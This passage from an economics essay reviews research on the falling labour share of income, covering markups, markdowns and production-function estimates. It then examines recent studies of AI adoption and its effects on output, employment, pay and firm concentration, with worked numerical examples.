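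However, this result depends on the estimated cost of capital, which fell with interest rates. If capital had cost 60 cents per dollar of pay in 2014, labour's elasticity would have fallen to 0.63. *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2021) reviews this research and describes further objections. Real interest rates rose sharply around 1980, so the same method gives a higher profit share before that rise than today. Changes in competition can hardly explain such large swings in both directions. The method may also miss *intangible capital*, such as product designs or ways of organising work, and count the return on it as pure profit.

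Barkai tested many scenarios for missing intangible capital, and none explained the whole increase in profits. Those that explained most of it required more missing capital in 2014 than all the capital in the official statistics. Intangible capital alone is therefore unlikely to explain the increase, though it could explain part of it, along with errors in measuring the cost of finance.

The profits that Barkai estimates also imply much lower markups than De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger find. Grossman and Oberfield calculate that, under constant returns to scale, these profits imply a rise in the average markup from 1.02 to 1.19. These figures compare value added with the cost of labour and capital. If purchased inputs are half of revenue, the same profits imply a markup over all costs of only about 1.09 in 2014.

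Traina and Ivan Kirov find that American manufacturers gained power over workers rather than customers. Traina estimates that the markup stayed near 1 from 1972 to 2014. The markdown for production workers was also about 1 until 1990, then rose to 1.2 during the 1990s and to just over 2 by 2014.

Most of this increase comes from a change in what plants spent. For each dollar of production workers' pay, they spent about 4 dollars on materials and energy in 1972 and 10 dollars in 2014. Because the estimated ratio of the two elasticities hardly changed, the method attributes nearly all of the change in this spending ratio to the markdown. Plants with a 10 per cent higher markdown have a labour share about one percentage point lower. From this, Traina estimates that the doubling of the markdown explains half of the fall in manufacturing's labour share.

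### When new technology looks like market power

Suppose a firm spends 80 per cent of its revenue on labour and materials, which have a combined elasticity of 0.88, so its markup is 0.88/0.80, or 1.10. It then automates some tasks with machines it owns. Spending on labour and materials falls to 70 per cent of revenue and their elasticity falls to 0.77, so the markup is still 1.10. A researcher who keeps using the old elasticity would calculate a markup of 0.88/0.70, or 1.26.

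Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Cody Tuttle (2022) make this objection in *Rising Markups or Changing Technology?*. In the main estimates of De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, the elasticity can change over time but is the same for all firms in an industry. When Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle let elasticities vary much more over time and between American manufacturing plants in the same industry, most or all of the measured rise in markups disappears. The gap between the two sets of estimates is also related to signs of new technology, such as spending on computers, which supports their explanation. Their evidence covers only manufacturing, so markups could still have risen elsewhere.

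The same objection applies to Traina's markdowns. Traina calculates that the markdown would have stayed at 1 if production workers' output elasticity had fallen steadily from 0.14 in 1972 to 0.06 in 2014, instead of remaining near 0.10. Traina considers such a fall unlikely, and reports similar results from re-estimating the production functions over shorter periods. But plants cut production jobs from more than 12 million to 8 million, mostly after 2000, and if machines had taken over much of that work, one would expect a large fall in the elasticity.

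Traina also finds that markdowns are about 1 per cent higher at plants that spend 10 per cent more per worker on computers. This may be because workers have less bargaining power when their employer can threaten to automate their jobs. But the same pattern would appear if plants with more computers had automated more tasks and the estimates missed this, because their estimated markdowns would then be too high.

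*Production Technology, Market Power, and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Velasquez, 2023), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates production functions for 21 American manufacturing sectors, allowing markups to change over time. In most sectors, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one. More capital per worker then raises labour's share, which rules out capital accumulation as a technological explanation for the fall.

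Velasquez compares capital accumulation and market power as explanations for the fall in labour's share, and this result favours market power. But it doesn't rule out automation, which lowers labour's share whatever the elasticity of substitution.

### Why the explanations add up to too much

Grossman and Oberfield found more than 12,000 works from the previous decade that mention both "labor share" and "decline". They conclude that the published explanations together account for the fall "many times over". When they wrote, labour's share in the official US series had fallen by about 8 percentage points from its 1950s peak. The profits that Barkai estimates can explain more than the whole fall since 1984. Grossman and Oberfield also discuss a study by Castro Vincenzi and Kleinman, which found that more expensive imported materials lowered labour's share by 6.2 points in the average industry,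 compared with an industry whose input prices didn't change.

Many studies compare industries, regions or firms over the same period. These comparisons can show that labour's share fell more where a new technology spread faster, but they don't capture changes that affect all of them, especially changes in wages.

Suppose labour's share is 60 per cent in two industries and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5. New tools make workers 20 per cent more productive in one industry and 10 per cent more productive in the other. At unchanged wages, labour's share would fall in both. But the tools also make workers more valuable to employers, and if firms can get more capital at the same price, wages rise by about 15 per cent in both industries. Labour's share becomes 59.4 per cent in the first and 60.6 per cent in the second, so the average is still 60.

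The tools didn't lower labour's average share, but a researcher who compares the industries concludes that they lowered it by 1.8 points. The researcher finds that an extra 10 per cent of productivity goes with a labour share 1.2 points lower, and applies that ratio to the average productivity gain of 15 per cent.

David Autor and Anna Salomons attribute a fall of about seven points in labour's share across 19 rich countries to automation. They measure automation by productivity growth in each industry, and estimate a coefficient of −0.58 for its effect on labour's share. Grossman and Oberfield calculate that the coefficient would be about −0.54 if all technical progress had made workers more productive and the elasticity of substitution were 0.65. In that case, higher wages would eventually cancel out the effect on labour's share. The estimate is therefore compatible with either a large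 long-run effect of automation or almost none.

Explanations also overlap. If a new technology helps large firms grow and they then raise their markups, one study may attribute the fall in labour's share to technology, another to concentration and a third to markups. Adding their estimates would count the same fall three times. Published estimates may also add up to too large a fall because researchers looking for its causes have less reason to write about forces that raised labour's share.

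One way to avoid double counting is to estimate the effects of several causes together. *Disentangling Various Explanations for the Declining Labor Share* (2025) does this for technology, intangible assets, market power and globalisation, using data from France, Germany, Hungary, Sweden and South Korea. But it measures technological change by spending on research and development, which would miss AI that a firm buys from a supplier. Decompositions like Mertens's also avoid double counting, because their parts must add up to 100 per cent, but they show only whether the elasticity, markup or markdown changed, not why.

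### What higher profits show about AI

A firm's profits can rise after it adopts AI even if labour's elasticity stays the same. Suppose a firm with revenue of 100 spends 40 on pay, 40 on purchased inputs and 20 on capital, so it makes no pure profit. It has constant returns to scale, and labour's elasticity is 0.40. The table shows four ways in which AI could raise its pure profit to 5 per cent of revenue.

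| How AI raises profit | Pay as a share of revenue | Markup | Markdown | Labour's elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI services that cost 5 replace labour that costs 10 | 30% | 1.05 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Better scheduling saves 5 per cent of every input | 38% | 1.05 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Pricing software lets the firm charge about 5 per cent more without losing sales | 38% | 1.05 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Workers accept an eighth less pay because the firm could automate their jobs | 35% | 1 | 1.14 | 0.40 |

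Labour's share falls in all four cases, but labour's elasticity falls only when AI services replace workers. A firm with higher profits and a lower labour share therefore does not necessarily depend less on labour.

Comparing pay with spending on purchased inputs helps narrow down why labour's share fell. If the firm improves its scheduling or raises its prices, it still spends equal amounts on the two. Pay falls relative to purchased inputs if AI replaces workers, but also if workers accept lower wages. Telling these two cases apart requires data on wages, employment and the tasks that people do. Employment figures alone may not be enough, because a firm that uses its power to hold down wages may also hire fewer people.

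Some of the extra profit may also be a return on intangible capital, if employees spent a year reorganising their work around AI before the benefits appeared.

Unchanged profits also don't show that labour's elasticity is unchanged. If competitors adopt the same AI services and force the firm to cut prices until its revenue is 95, its pure profit disappears. The savings go to customers, but labour's elasticity is still 0.32.

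## Measuring AI's effect on labour's share so far

Researchers need to know labour's output elasticity before and after firms adopt AI to tell how much of a fall in labour's share comes from technology and how much from market power. Studies of AI have not yet estimated how that elasticity changes. They compare output, pay or jobs between workers, firms or industries that use AI to different degrees, and some then infer what happened to labour's share. Those estimates range from a fall of nearly three percentage points to a slight rise, and much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure AI and what they compare.

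### Exposure, adoption and spending

*Exposure* is the part of a job's work that AI could do. Researchers rate the tasks in each occupation and average the ratings over the occupations in a firm or industry. If they use employment records from before AI spread, a firm's decision to adopt AI can't have affected its score, which makes it easier to study cause and effect. But two firms with the same mix of jobs get the same score even if only one of them uses AI. Exposure can also be much higher than actual use. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) cites research on how people use Claude, which found that AI could in theory do 94 per cent of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but only 33 per cent showed meaningful use.

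*Adoption* is whether a firm uses AI at all, which researchers usually measure with surveys. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reports that about 18 per cent of American firms in the Census Bureau's survey had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41 per cent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Kharazian and colleagues report that the figure for firms was about 78 per cent in a survey of senior executives from the same months. In *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) attribute such gaps largely to survey design. Yes-or-no answers also don't distinguish a firm with one chatbot subscription from a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI.

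*Spending* shows when a firm started paying for AI and how much it pays, but leaves out free tools, AI bundled with other software, and AI built by the firm's own engineers. The amounts are still small next to payroll. Firms surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026) spent 1,358 dollars per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend 2,068 dollars in 2026. If an employee costs 90,000 dollars a year, that is 1.5 per cent of payroll, rising to 2.3 per cent. AI could still have a large effect, because it can cost far less than the labour it replaces, as Stevens found for freelance work. If it costs a tenth as much, a firm that spends 1.5 per cent of payroll on AI could replace labour worth 15 per cent of payroll, although firms also buy AI for work that nobody did before.

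Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, surveys the available measures of AI and argues that they can lead to different conclusions. Some track who invents AI and others who uses it. Some count only the AI that a firm builds, and some reflect what investors believe about a firm instead of what it does. Suppose a software company hires engineers to develop an AI accounting tool, and its customers then need fewer bookkeepers. A researcher who counts AI patents or AI engineers would find that AI is associated with more pay to workers, and one who surveys the tool's users would find the opposite.

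### Workers, firms or sectors

Comparing workers shows whether people who use AI earn more or work longer than similar people who don't. It can't measure labour's share, because a worker's pay record doesn't include the value of what the firm produced. It also misses effects on colleagues and on people in other jobs.

Firms' accounts include both pay and revenue. But firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and more productive than other firms to begin with, so researchers have to separate the effect of AI from the reasons for adopting it. Firm-level estimates also miss part of the change in an industry's labour share if adopters with a low labour share win customers from firms with a high one.

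Data on whole sectors include those shifts, as well as new firms and closures, but sectors differ in many ways besides AI. In all three kinds of study, comparing more and less exposed groups leaves out changes that affect both, such as a general rise in wages.

### Sectors with more exposure to AI

In *AI, Output, and Employment*, Johnston and Makridis (2026) use records that cover nearly all US employers. They calculate each industry's exposure to AI in each state from the occupations it employed there before the pandemic. The oil industry's exposure differs between Texas and Oklahoma, for example, because it employed a different mix of programmers and bid writers in each state. They then compare how output, jobs and pay changed between 2017 and 2024 at different levels of exposure, after removing changes common to a whole state or a whole industry in a given year.

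In an article for the website ProMarket, Makridis and Johnston report that by 2024 one standard deviation more exposure to AI had raised an industry's output by about 10 per cent, its employment by 3.9 per cent and its wage bill by 4.8 per cent. A standard deviation here is roughly the typical distance between an industry's exposure and the average. The working paper's abstract gives 7 per cent for output but no year, so that figure may be an average over a longer period.

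They assume that labour's share starts at about 60 per cent, so workers receive 60 of every 100 dollars of output. When output rises to 110 dollars, pay rises by 4.8 per cent, from 60 to 62.9 dollars, so workers get 2.9 of the extra ten dollars, or 29 per cent. Labour's share falls by 2.8 percentage points, to 57.2 per cent (62.9/110).

The ProMarket article gives the fall in labour's share as five percentage points. That appears to be the gap between the growth of output and the growth of pay, which is roughly the percentage fall in the share. Five per cent of a 60 per cent share is only three percentage points. The working paper's abstract reports a fall in labour's share but gives no number. The table repeats the calculation for both estimates of output, assuming the same rise in jobs and pay.

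| | Output up 10% | Output up 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the extra output that goes to labour | 29% | 41% |
| Labour's share, starting from 60% | 57.2% | 58.8% |
| Fall in labour's share | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Output per worker | +5.9% | +3.0% |
| Pay per worker | +0.9% | +0.9% |

Switching from one output figure to the other more than halves the calculated fall in labour's share. The calculation also combines output that is adjusted for price changes with pay that isn't, which would exaggerate the fall if prices had dropped in exposed sectors. If those prices had dropped by about 5 per cent, labour's share would not have changed. Comparing the same industry across states limits this problem, because a price change common to the whole industry cancels out.

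Makridis and Johnston conclude that the other 71 per cent of the gain goes to capital as profit, but their figures show only that it doesn't go to wages. It could also cover the cost of computers and software, depreciation or taxes. The figures also don't show whether technology or market power lowered labour's share. A fall from 60 to 57.2 per cent could mean that labour's elasticity fell from 0.60 to 0.572 while markups and markdowns stayed the same, or that the elasticity stayed at 0.60 and the markup multiplied by the markdown rose by 5 per cent.

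The results differ by kind of exposure, which fits the task model better than a general rise in market power. Employment rises by about 4 per cent where a person has to work with the AI, and wages rise too. Where AI can do the work alone, employment doesn't change significantly and total pay falls slightly. But employers may also find it easier to hold down pay where AI could do the job, which would raise the markdown.

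### Effects that begin before ChatGPT

Johnston and Makridis find that output and employment in exposed sectors began to outpace those in less exposed sectors in 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They attribute this to business tools already on sale, such as GitHub Copilot for programmers, Jasper for marketing copy and Microsoft's applications built on GPT-3. They also note that venture capital investment in AI start-ups rose by 139 per cent that year.

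Use of AI was still rare. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates that 4.8 per cent of private companies used AI in production in 2021 and 5.2 per cent in 2022, including companies that had only tested it. These companies were larger than average. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) analyses surveys in which companies that used AI employed between 13 and 21 per cent of workers. But many of them were using older kinds of AI, such as machine vision, which are largely unrelated to the tools that Johnston and Makridis describe.

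The pandemic is a plausible alternative explanation. Researchers at Brookings warn that occupations exposed to AI may also differ in how much firms over-hired during the pandemic and in how easily people can work from home. Johnston and Makridis remove shocks common to a state or an industry, but an industry's offices in one state may employ more people who can work remotely than its offices in another. If those offices grew faster in 2021, Johnston and Makridis would mistake that growth for an effect of AI.

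In the later paper *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels measure reported AI use instead of exposure. Industries in states where workers use more AI had stronger output growth after 2020, and somewhat more employment growth, though the employment estimate is imprecise. The output pattern does not appear when they measure AI use with a Census survey of firms, where the data vary only by industry. They call the results descriptive, which seems right, since growing industries may simply have more money to spend on AI.

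The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with what firms report. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) calculates from its survey of finance executives that AI raised revenue per worker in 2025 by about 0.8 per cent in high-skill services and finance, and about 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Even a gain of 0.8 per cent a year from 2021 to 2024 would total only about 3 per cent, while the higher output estimate implies a 5.9 per cent difference between sectors one standard deviation apart. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, also concludes that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes.

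The 2021 start and the size of the gains together suggest that Johnston and Makridis's estimates include something besides AI, although executives don't see every effect, such as the growth of new firms. The fall of 2.8 points is therefore better read as an upper estimate of AI's effect in these sectors.

### What happens to tasks inside a firm

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, look for substitution at a much finer level, using American résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023. They identify the employees who build AI applications at each firm, use a language model to work out what those applications do, and measure how closely each application resembles the tasks in the firm's other jobs. If a bank's engineers build software to detect fraud, for example, fraud checks count as exposed to AI at that bank but not necessarily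 at its competitors.

Hampole and colleagues find that firms advertise less for skills related to tasks that their own AI can do. A one-standard-deviation increase in a task's exposure to AI lowers relative demand for those skills by about 2 per cent. They compare tasks within the same occupation, firm and year, so a general hiring slump at the firm can't explain the result.

The effect on the occupation as a whole depends on the average exposure of its tasks, which lowers demand for its workers, and on whether that exposure is spread over all the tasks or concentrated in a few. Suppose an office worker spends eight hours a week on each of five tasks. If AI takes over expense reports entirely, the worker can spend ten hours on each of the other four. If AI instead does a fifth of every task, there is no untouched task to move to, and the firm has more reason to employ fewer people.

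Firms that build AI may differ from other firms, so Hampole and colleagues use differences in hiring that arise from where firms recruit. A firm that has always recruited from a particular university finds AI cheaper to adopt when that university starts to produce more AI specialists. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure to AI lowers its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5 per cent over five years. A one-standard-deviation increase in the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks raises the share by about 7.5 per cent.

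AI also makes the firms that adopt it grow faster in revenue, profits and employment. Within firms, employment in highly exposed occupations, those near the 90th percentile of pay, falls by about 3 per cent relative to the least exposed. Once Hampole and colleagues include firm growth, these occupations slightly increase their share of total employment. Business, financial and engineering occupations still lose nearly 2 per cent of their employment share over five years. Food preparation also loses employment share, although AI does hardly any of its tasks, because restaurants and similar businesses adopt less AI and grow more slowly.

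This is the best evidence so far that AI takes over tasks, which is the first part of the claim about labour's elasticity. It doesn't show how far the elasticity fell, because Hampole and colleagues don't measure how much of a firm's output depends on the tasks AI took over. The data also end before most firms used generative AI, and they don't cover AI that firms buy from suppliers.

### What firms report

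Census Bureau surveys show that few firms using AI link it to job cuts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a nationally representative survey from November 2025 to January 2026. Eighteen per cent of firms, with 32 per cent of employees, used AI in at least one business function. Of these adopters, 57 per cent used it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Sixty-six per cent used AI to augment workers' tasks, and only 2 per cent reported cutting jobs.

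Firms may say that AI augments their workers even when it has taken over some of their tasks. If AI drafts a contract and a lawyer corrects it, the firm may say that AI is helping the lawyer. In the task model, however, drafting has moved to AI and only correcting remains with the lawyer, so labour's output elasticity has fallen. Even if AI only makes workers more productive at the tasks they keep, labour's output elasticity falls if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. The 66 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of adopters depend on labour as much as before.

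Bonney and colleagues also find that employment tends to decline at firms that use AI in more business functions or have invested in it for their operations. After accounting for this deeper use, they find no such link for use by individual workers. The effects of letting staff ask a chatbot questions may therefore not predict the effects of running a firm's invoicing on AI. This is a correlation, and firms in trouble may turn to AI to save money, but it suggests that the 2 per cent could rise as firms integrate AI further.

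The finance executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expect AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4 per cent in 2026. Large companies expect to cut jobs and smaller ones to add a few. Over three years, executives expect routine clerical work to shrink by more than two percentage points of employment, partly offset by more engineers, data analysts and other technical staff. Gains in revenue per worker are most closely associated with investing in AI to improve products or to reach and serve customers better, rather than only to cut costs.

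In an earlier Census survey, Chequer and colleagues find that 83 per cent of AI users reported no change in their workforce, 10 per cent an increase and 6 per cent a cut. They also link firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022 to the tax records of their employees. After adoption, pay grew on average by 2 to 3 per cent more for workers in the most exposed tenth of occupations than for others in the same firm. But at the few firms that said AI had reduced their workforce, exposed workers' pay growth fell behind by around 6 to 7 per cent. Even where exposed workers' pay rises, labour's share can still fall if output rises faster.

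### Linking AI spending and adoption to employment

Kharazian and colleagues, who work for the payments company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs, link AI purchases to employment at 21,559 American firms. They date adoption to the first of three consecutive months in which a firm spends at least 100 dollars on AI. Over the next two years, headcount at the third of adopters with the highest initial spending per employee was 10.2 per cent higher than at similar firms that had not yet adopted. Headcount at the other two-thirds did not change significantly. Entry-level jobs grew by 12 per cent at the highest-spending third, and the gains were largest in the information sector.

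These headcounts come from online professional profiles. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study by economists at the Danish central bank, uses wage records for every employee and finds the opposite. It compares employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at adopters had fallen 11 per cent further below trend than at non-adopters. The whole gap comes from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people rather than dismissing staff. Employment was 25 per cent below trend in occupations exposed to AI and 7 per cent below in others. Wages did not respond.

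The two studies may both be right about their own firms, since an American software company that spends heavily on AI differs from a small Danish firm that reports using it in a survey. But their comparisons can also be biased in opposite directions. A firm may start buying AI because it is about to expand, in which case Kharazian and colleagues credit AI with growth that would have happened anyway. If the Danish firms adopted AI after unusually fast growth, Bonin and colleagues would attribute a normal slowdown to AI.

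Neither study shows what happened to labour's share. At the American firms that spent heavily, the share fell only if value added grew faster than payroll. At the Danish firms, employment fell while wages stayed the same, so payroll fell by about 11 per cent relative to non-adopters. If their value added fell by as much, labour's share did not change.

### Studies that measure labour's share directly

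Zhu, Chen and Zhang, in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share*, study companies listed on China's stock exchanges from 2008 to 2022. They count how often 221 AI terms appear in management's discussion of the year's results, and measure labour's share as cash paid to and for employees divided by revenue. This share averages 13.2 per cent. A company's labour share tends to be slightly higher in years when it mentions AI more.

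Zhu and colleagues report that 10 per cent more AI raises labour's share by 2.3 percentage points, but their coefficient implies a rise of only 0.02 points, about a hundredth as much. The coefficient is 0.0023 for each unit of the logarithm of one plus the number of AI terms, and a 10 per cent rise in that sum adds about 0.1 to the logarithm. If a company went from no AI terms to nine, its labour share would rise by about half a percentage point.

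Other choices by Zhu and colleagues also make their results more likely to show a rise in labour's share. They hold each firm's profitability constant, although higher profits are one way AI could lower labour's share. Companies that mention AI also hire more technical and research staff, so some of the higher pay may be the cost of building AI. A company can also write about AI without using it, though Zhu and colleagues get a similar result when they count AI patents instead of mentions.

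The study concludes that AI is not replacing labour, partly because firms that mention AI have fewer fixed assets per employee. But it acknowledges that firms mostly acquire AI as software and systems that are not counted as fixed assets. The study is decent evidence that Chinese companies did not quickly shed labour when they adopted earlier forms of AI, but weak evidence about labour's output elasticity in those companies.

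Minniti, Prettner and Venturini find in *Unslicing the pie* that, across European regions since 2000, each doubling of a region's AI innovation goes with a fall of 0.7 to 1.6 per cent in labour's share. They estimate that AI may have lowered the share by 0.20 to 0.46 percentage points in total, from an average of 52 per cent. Their measure captures where people invent AI, which may not be where they use it. A region's labour share also includes shifts between firms, which Zhu and colleagues leave out because they compare each company with itself. The opposite signs of the two results therefore don't contradict each other, and both effects are small.

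### How labour's share can fall without job losses

Labour's share equals average pay divided by output per worker, so it can fall while employment grows, and small employment effects are not evidence against a falling share. In Johnston and Makridis's higher estimate, employment rises by 3.9 per cent, but labour's share falls because output per worker rises by 5.9 per cent and pay per worker by only 0.9 per cent.

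They are no evidence against a falling output elasticity either. Suppose a competitive firm has value added of 100 and a payroll of 60, and AI takes over some tasks, so that labour's elasticity falls from 0.60 to 0.57. If value added stayed at 100, the firm would cut its payroll to 57. But if lower costs help it increase value added to 105.3, its payroll is 57 per cent of that, or 60 again, and at unchanged wages it employs as many people as before. Hampole and colleagues find this offset, although part of such growth may come at the expense of competitors and their workers.

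Labour's share can also change some time after AI takes over tasks. Executives in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues estimated that AI raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8 per cent in 2025, well above the gain in revenue per worker. If an accountant finishes the monthly report in half the time, but the firm sells no more and keeps the accountant on the same salary, labour's share stays the same even though AI now does part of the work. The share would fall once the firm used the spare time to grow or stopped replacing people who left.

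Most firms have not reached that stage. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in four countries, over 80 per cent of whom said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years. Over the next three years, the executives expect AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent and cut jobs by 0.7 per cent. If average pay and prices didn't change, that would lower a labour share of 60 per cent to 59.1 per cent.

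### Which studies estimate an output elasticity

None of these studies estimates how AI has changed labour's output elasticity. Johnston and Makridis infer a fall in labour's share from output and pay. Zhu and colleagues and Minniti and colleagues measure the share itself. Hampole, Bonney, Baslandze, Chequer, Kharazian, Bonin and Yotzov, each with colleagues, study tasks, jobs, pay or productivity, which give only indirect evidence about the elasticity.

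Highfill and Samuels come closer, because they use the official accounts of the sources of growth in each American industry. In these accounts, labour's contribution is the growth of labour input multiplied by labour's share, which assumes that the share equals the elasticity. After 2021, labour's contribution to annual growth was 0.76 percentage points lower in industries that use a lot of AI, relative to other industries and to earlier trends. Highfill and Samuels interpret this as a sign that AI saves labour.

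In the averages they report, the relative decline in AI-intensive industries comes entirely from a jump in labour's contribution in other industries. That contribution rose from 0.07 points a year before 2022 to 0.94 points in 2022 and 2023, probably because businesses such as restaurants and hotels were rehiring after the pandemic. In the AI-intensive industries, labour's contribution rose slightly over the same periods, from 0.74 to 0.86 points. Their finding that AI raises productivity is also fragile, because it loses statistical significance when they classify industries by AI use in 2018 instead of 2022.

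*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) sets out a method that estimates a production function, using the procedure of Ackerberg and colleagues. The method lets exposure to AI change a firm's productivity after 2022, but keeps the elasticities of labour and capital the same before and after. If AI shifts tasks from labour to capital, the method will record the shift as a change in productivity. Suppose labour's elasticity falls by 0.05 at exposed firms and capital's rises by 0.05. A firm with twice the average capital per worker would then appear 3.5 per cent more productive, and a firm with half the average 3.5 per cent less productive, even if AI had not changed the efficiency of either.

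## Working out when a lower labour elasticity makes large firms larger

AI can lower labour's output elasticity across an industry without changing the relative size of any firm in it. For example, every firm in an industry might have constant returns to scale, pay the same input prices and face a demand elasticity of 5. A firm that is 10 per cent more productive than its competitors then has unit costs 1/1.1 times theirs, and its price is lower by the same proportion. It sells 1.1^5 times as many units at 1/1.1 of the price, so its sales are 1.1^4, or 1.46, times theirs. This calculation doesn't involve labour's elasticity, so if AI takes over tasks in every firm and lowers that elasticity from 0.6 to 0.4, the more productive firm's sales are still 46 per cent higher.

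For concentration to rise, something else has to change too. Returns to scale may increase, firms may be able to grow without raising wages as much, or large firms may automate more than small ones.

### Higher returns to scale

In Robert Lucas's 1978 model of firm size, firms take the price of their product as given, and the limit on their size is the manager's attention. A manager who doubles the workers and machines in the firm gets less than twice the output. If X is a bundle of all the inputs that the firm can vary and A is its efficiency, output is

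Y = A × X^ν

The exponent ν (nu) is the sum of the output elasticities of all the variable inputs, and is below one. The firm expands until one more unit of X adds output worth just what it costs. With c as the cost of X relative to the price of output, this means

ν × A × X^(ν−1) = c

Solving for X gives X = (νA/c)^(1/(1−ν)). Every firm has the same ν and c, so X is proportional to A^(1/(1−ν)). Substituting this into the production function shows that output is also proportional to A^(1/(1−ν)).

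Suppose the elasticities are 0.5 for labour and 0.3 for other inputs, so ν is 0.80 and the exponent on A is 5. A firm that is 10 per cent more efficient than another produces 1.1^5 times as much, or 61 per cent more. If AI takes over tasks that account for 0.1 of labour's elasticity, labour's elasticity falls to 0.4, AI's is 0.1, and ν is still 0.80. The more efficient firm is still 61 per cent larger, and concentration doesn't change.

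If AI's elasticity is instead 0.15, which is more than the fall in labour's elasticity, ν rises to 0.85 and the exponent to 6.7. The same 10 per cent advantage in efficiency now makes a firm 89 per cent larger. In an industry of ten firms, two of which are 20 per cent more efficient than the other eight, the two leaders' combined share of sales rises from 38 to 46 per cent.

AI might raise ν if it made large organisations easier to run, for example by doing scheduling and reporting for managers. It could also lower ν for a while. If a firm moves tasks from workers to servers whose capacity it can't expand this year, the elasticities of its variable inputs sum to 0.70. Until it can add servers, a 10 per cent rise in efficiency increases its output by 37 per cent instead of 61 per cent.

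*Capital Intensity and Firm Dynamics* (Desazars, 2026) lists rising returns to scale among the possible reasons why sales have shifted between American firms. An increase of 0.05 in returns to scale (ν) is enough to change concentration a good deal, but estimates of labour's elasticity alone differ by more than that from one method to another. A researcher who finds that labour's elasticity has fallen therefore has to estimate the other elasticities just as carefully before concluding anything about firm size.

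### Growing without raising wages

A firm that wants many more workers may have to pay higher wages to attract them. This limits how far a productive firm expands, and the limit is weaker when production depends less on labour.

Suppose a firm has constant returns to scale and a demand elasticity of 5, as before, but has to raise wages by 1 per cent to attract 4 per cent more workers. Economists call this a *labour-supply elasticity* of 4. Labour's output elasticity is 0.6, and the firm becomes 1 per cent more productive. The rise in its sales, r per cent, follows in four steps:

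1. If wages stayed the same, unit cost and price would fall by 1 per cent and sales would rise by 4 per cent.
2. The firm spends a constant fraction of its sales on pay, so its payroll also rises by r per cent. Four-fifths of the increase pays for extra workers and one-fifth for higher wages, so wages rise by r/5 per cent.
3. Higher wages raise unit cost by labour's elasticity times the wage increase, which is 0.6 × r/5, or 0.12r per cent.
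4. Unit cost therefore falls by 1 − 0.12r per cent, and sales rise by four times as much. Solving r = 4 × (1 − 0.12r) gives r = 4/1.48, or 2.7.

If AI lowers labour's elasticity to 0.4, the wage increase adds only 0.08r per cent to unit cost, and r is 4/1.32, or 3.0. With e as the demand elasticity, s as the labour-supply elasticity and b as labour's output elasticity, the general formula is

response of sales to productivity = (e − 1) / [1 + b × (e − 1)/(1 + s)]

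The table shows the response for several labour-supply elasticities when the demand elasticity is 5.

| Labour-supply elasticity | Labour's output elasticity 0.6 | Labour's output elasticity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Unlimited (the firm can hire at a fixed wage) | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The most productive firms gain share even if automation lowers labour's elasticity equally at every firm, because they had to raise wages most. But the gain is modest. In the industry of ten firms, with a labour-supply elasticity of 4, cutting labour's elasticity by a third raises the two leading firms' share from 29 to 30 per cent.

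The calculation also assumes that firms can buy as much AI as they like at a fixed price. If a growing firm has to bid for scarce engineers to run its AI, automation still leaves it with a cost that rises as it grows.

### Large firms that automate more

Suppose a firm automates tasks that make up 10 per cent of its costs, and the AI costs 30 per cent less than the workers did. Its unit cost falls by 3 per cent. If it cuts its price by the same percentage and the demand elasticity is 5, its sales rise by a factor of 0.97^(−4), or 13 per cent, relative to those of competitors that didn't automate. If every firm does the same, relative prices and sales don't change.

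In the earlier example, a firm replaced labour costing 10 with AI services costing 7, which cut its total costs by 3 per cent and lowered its labour elasticity from 0.60 to 0.52. Suppose adoption has the same effects here, and the largest firms have 40 per cent of an industry's sales. If only the largest firms adopt, their share rises to 43 per cent and the industry's average labour elasticity falls to 0.56. If all firms adopt, the average falls further, to 0.52, but the largest firms' share stays at 40 per cent. If only the smaller firms adopt, the largest firms' share drops to 37 per cent. The size of the fall in labour's elasticity is therefore a poor predictor of the change in concentration.

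When automation has a fixed cost, large firms are more likely than small ones to adopt it, because they can spread the cost over more output. With a demand elasticity of 5, a firm charges a markup of 1.25 and keeps a fifth of its sales as profit before fixed costs. A 13 per cent rise in sales therefore adds profit equal to 2.6 per cent of the firm's original sales. If automating the tasks costs a fixed million dollars a year, it is profitable only for firms with original sales above about 39 million dollars. If the fixed cost is 50,000 dollars, the threshold falls to 1.9 million.

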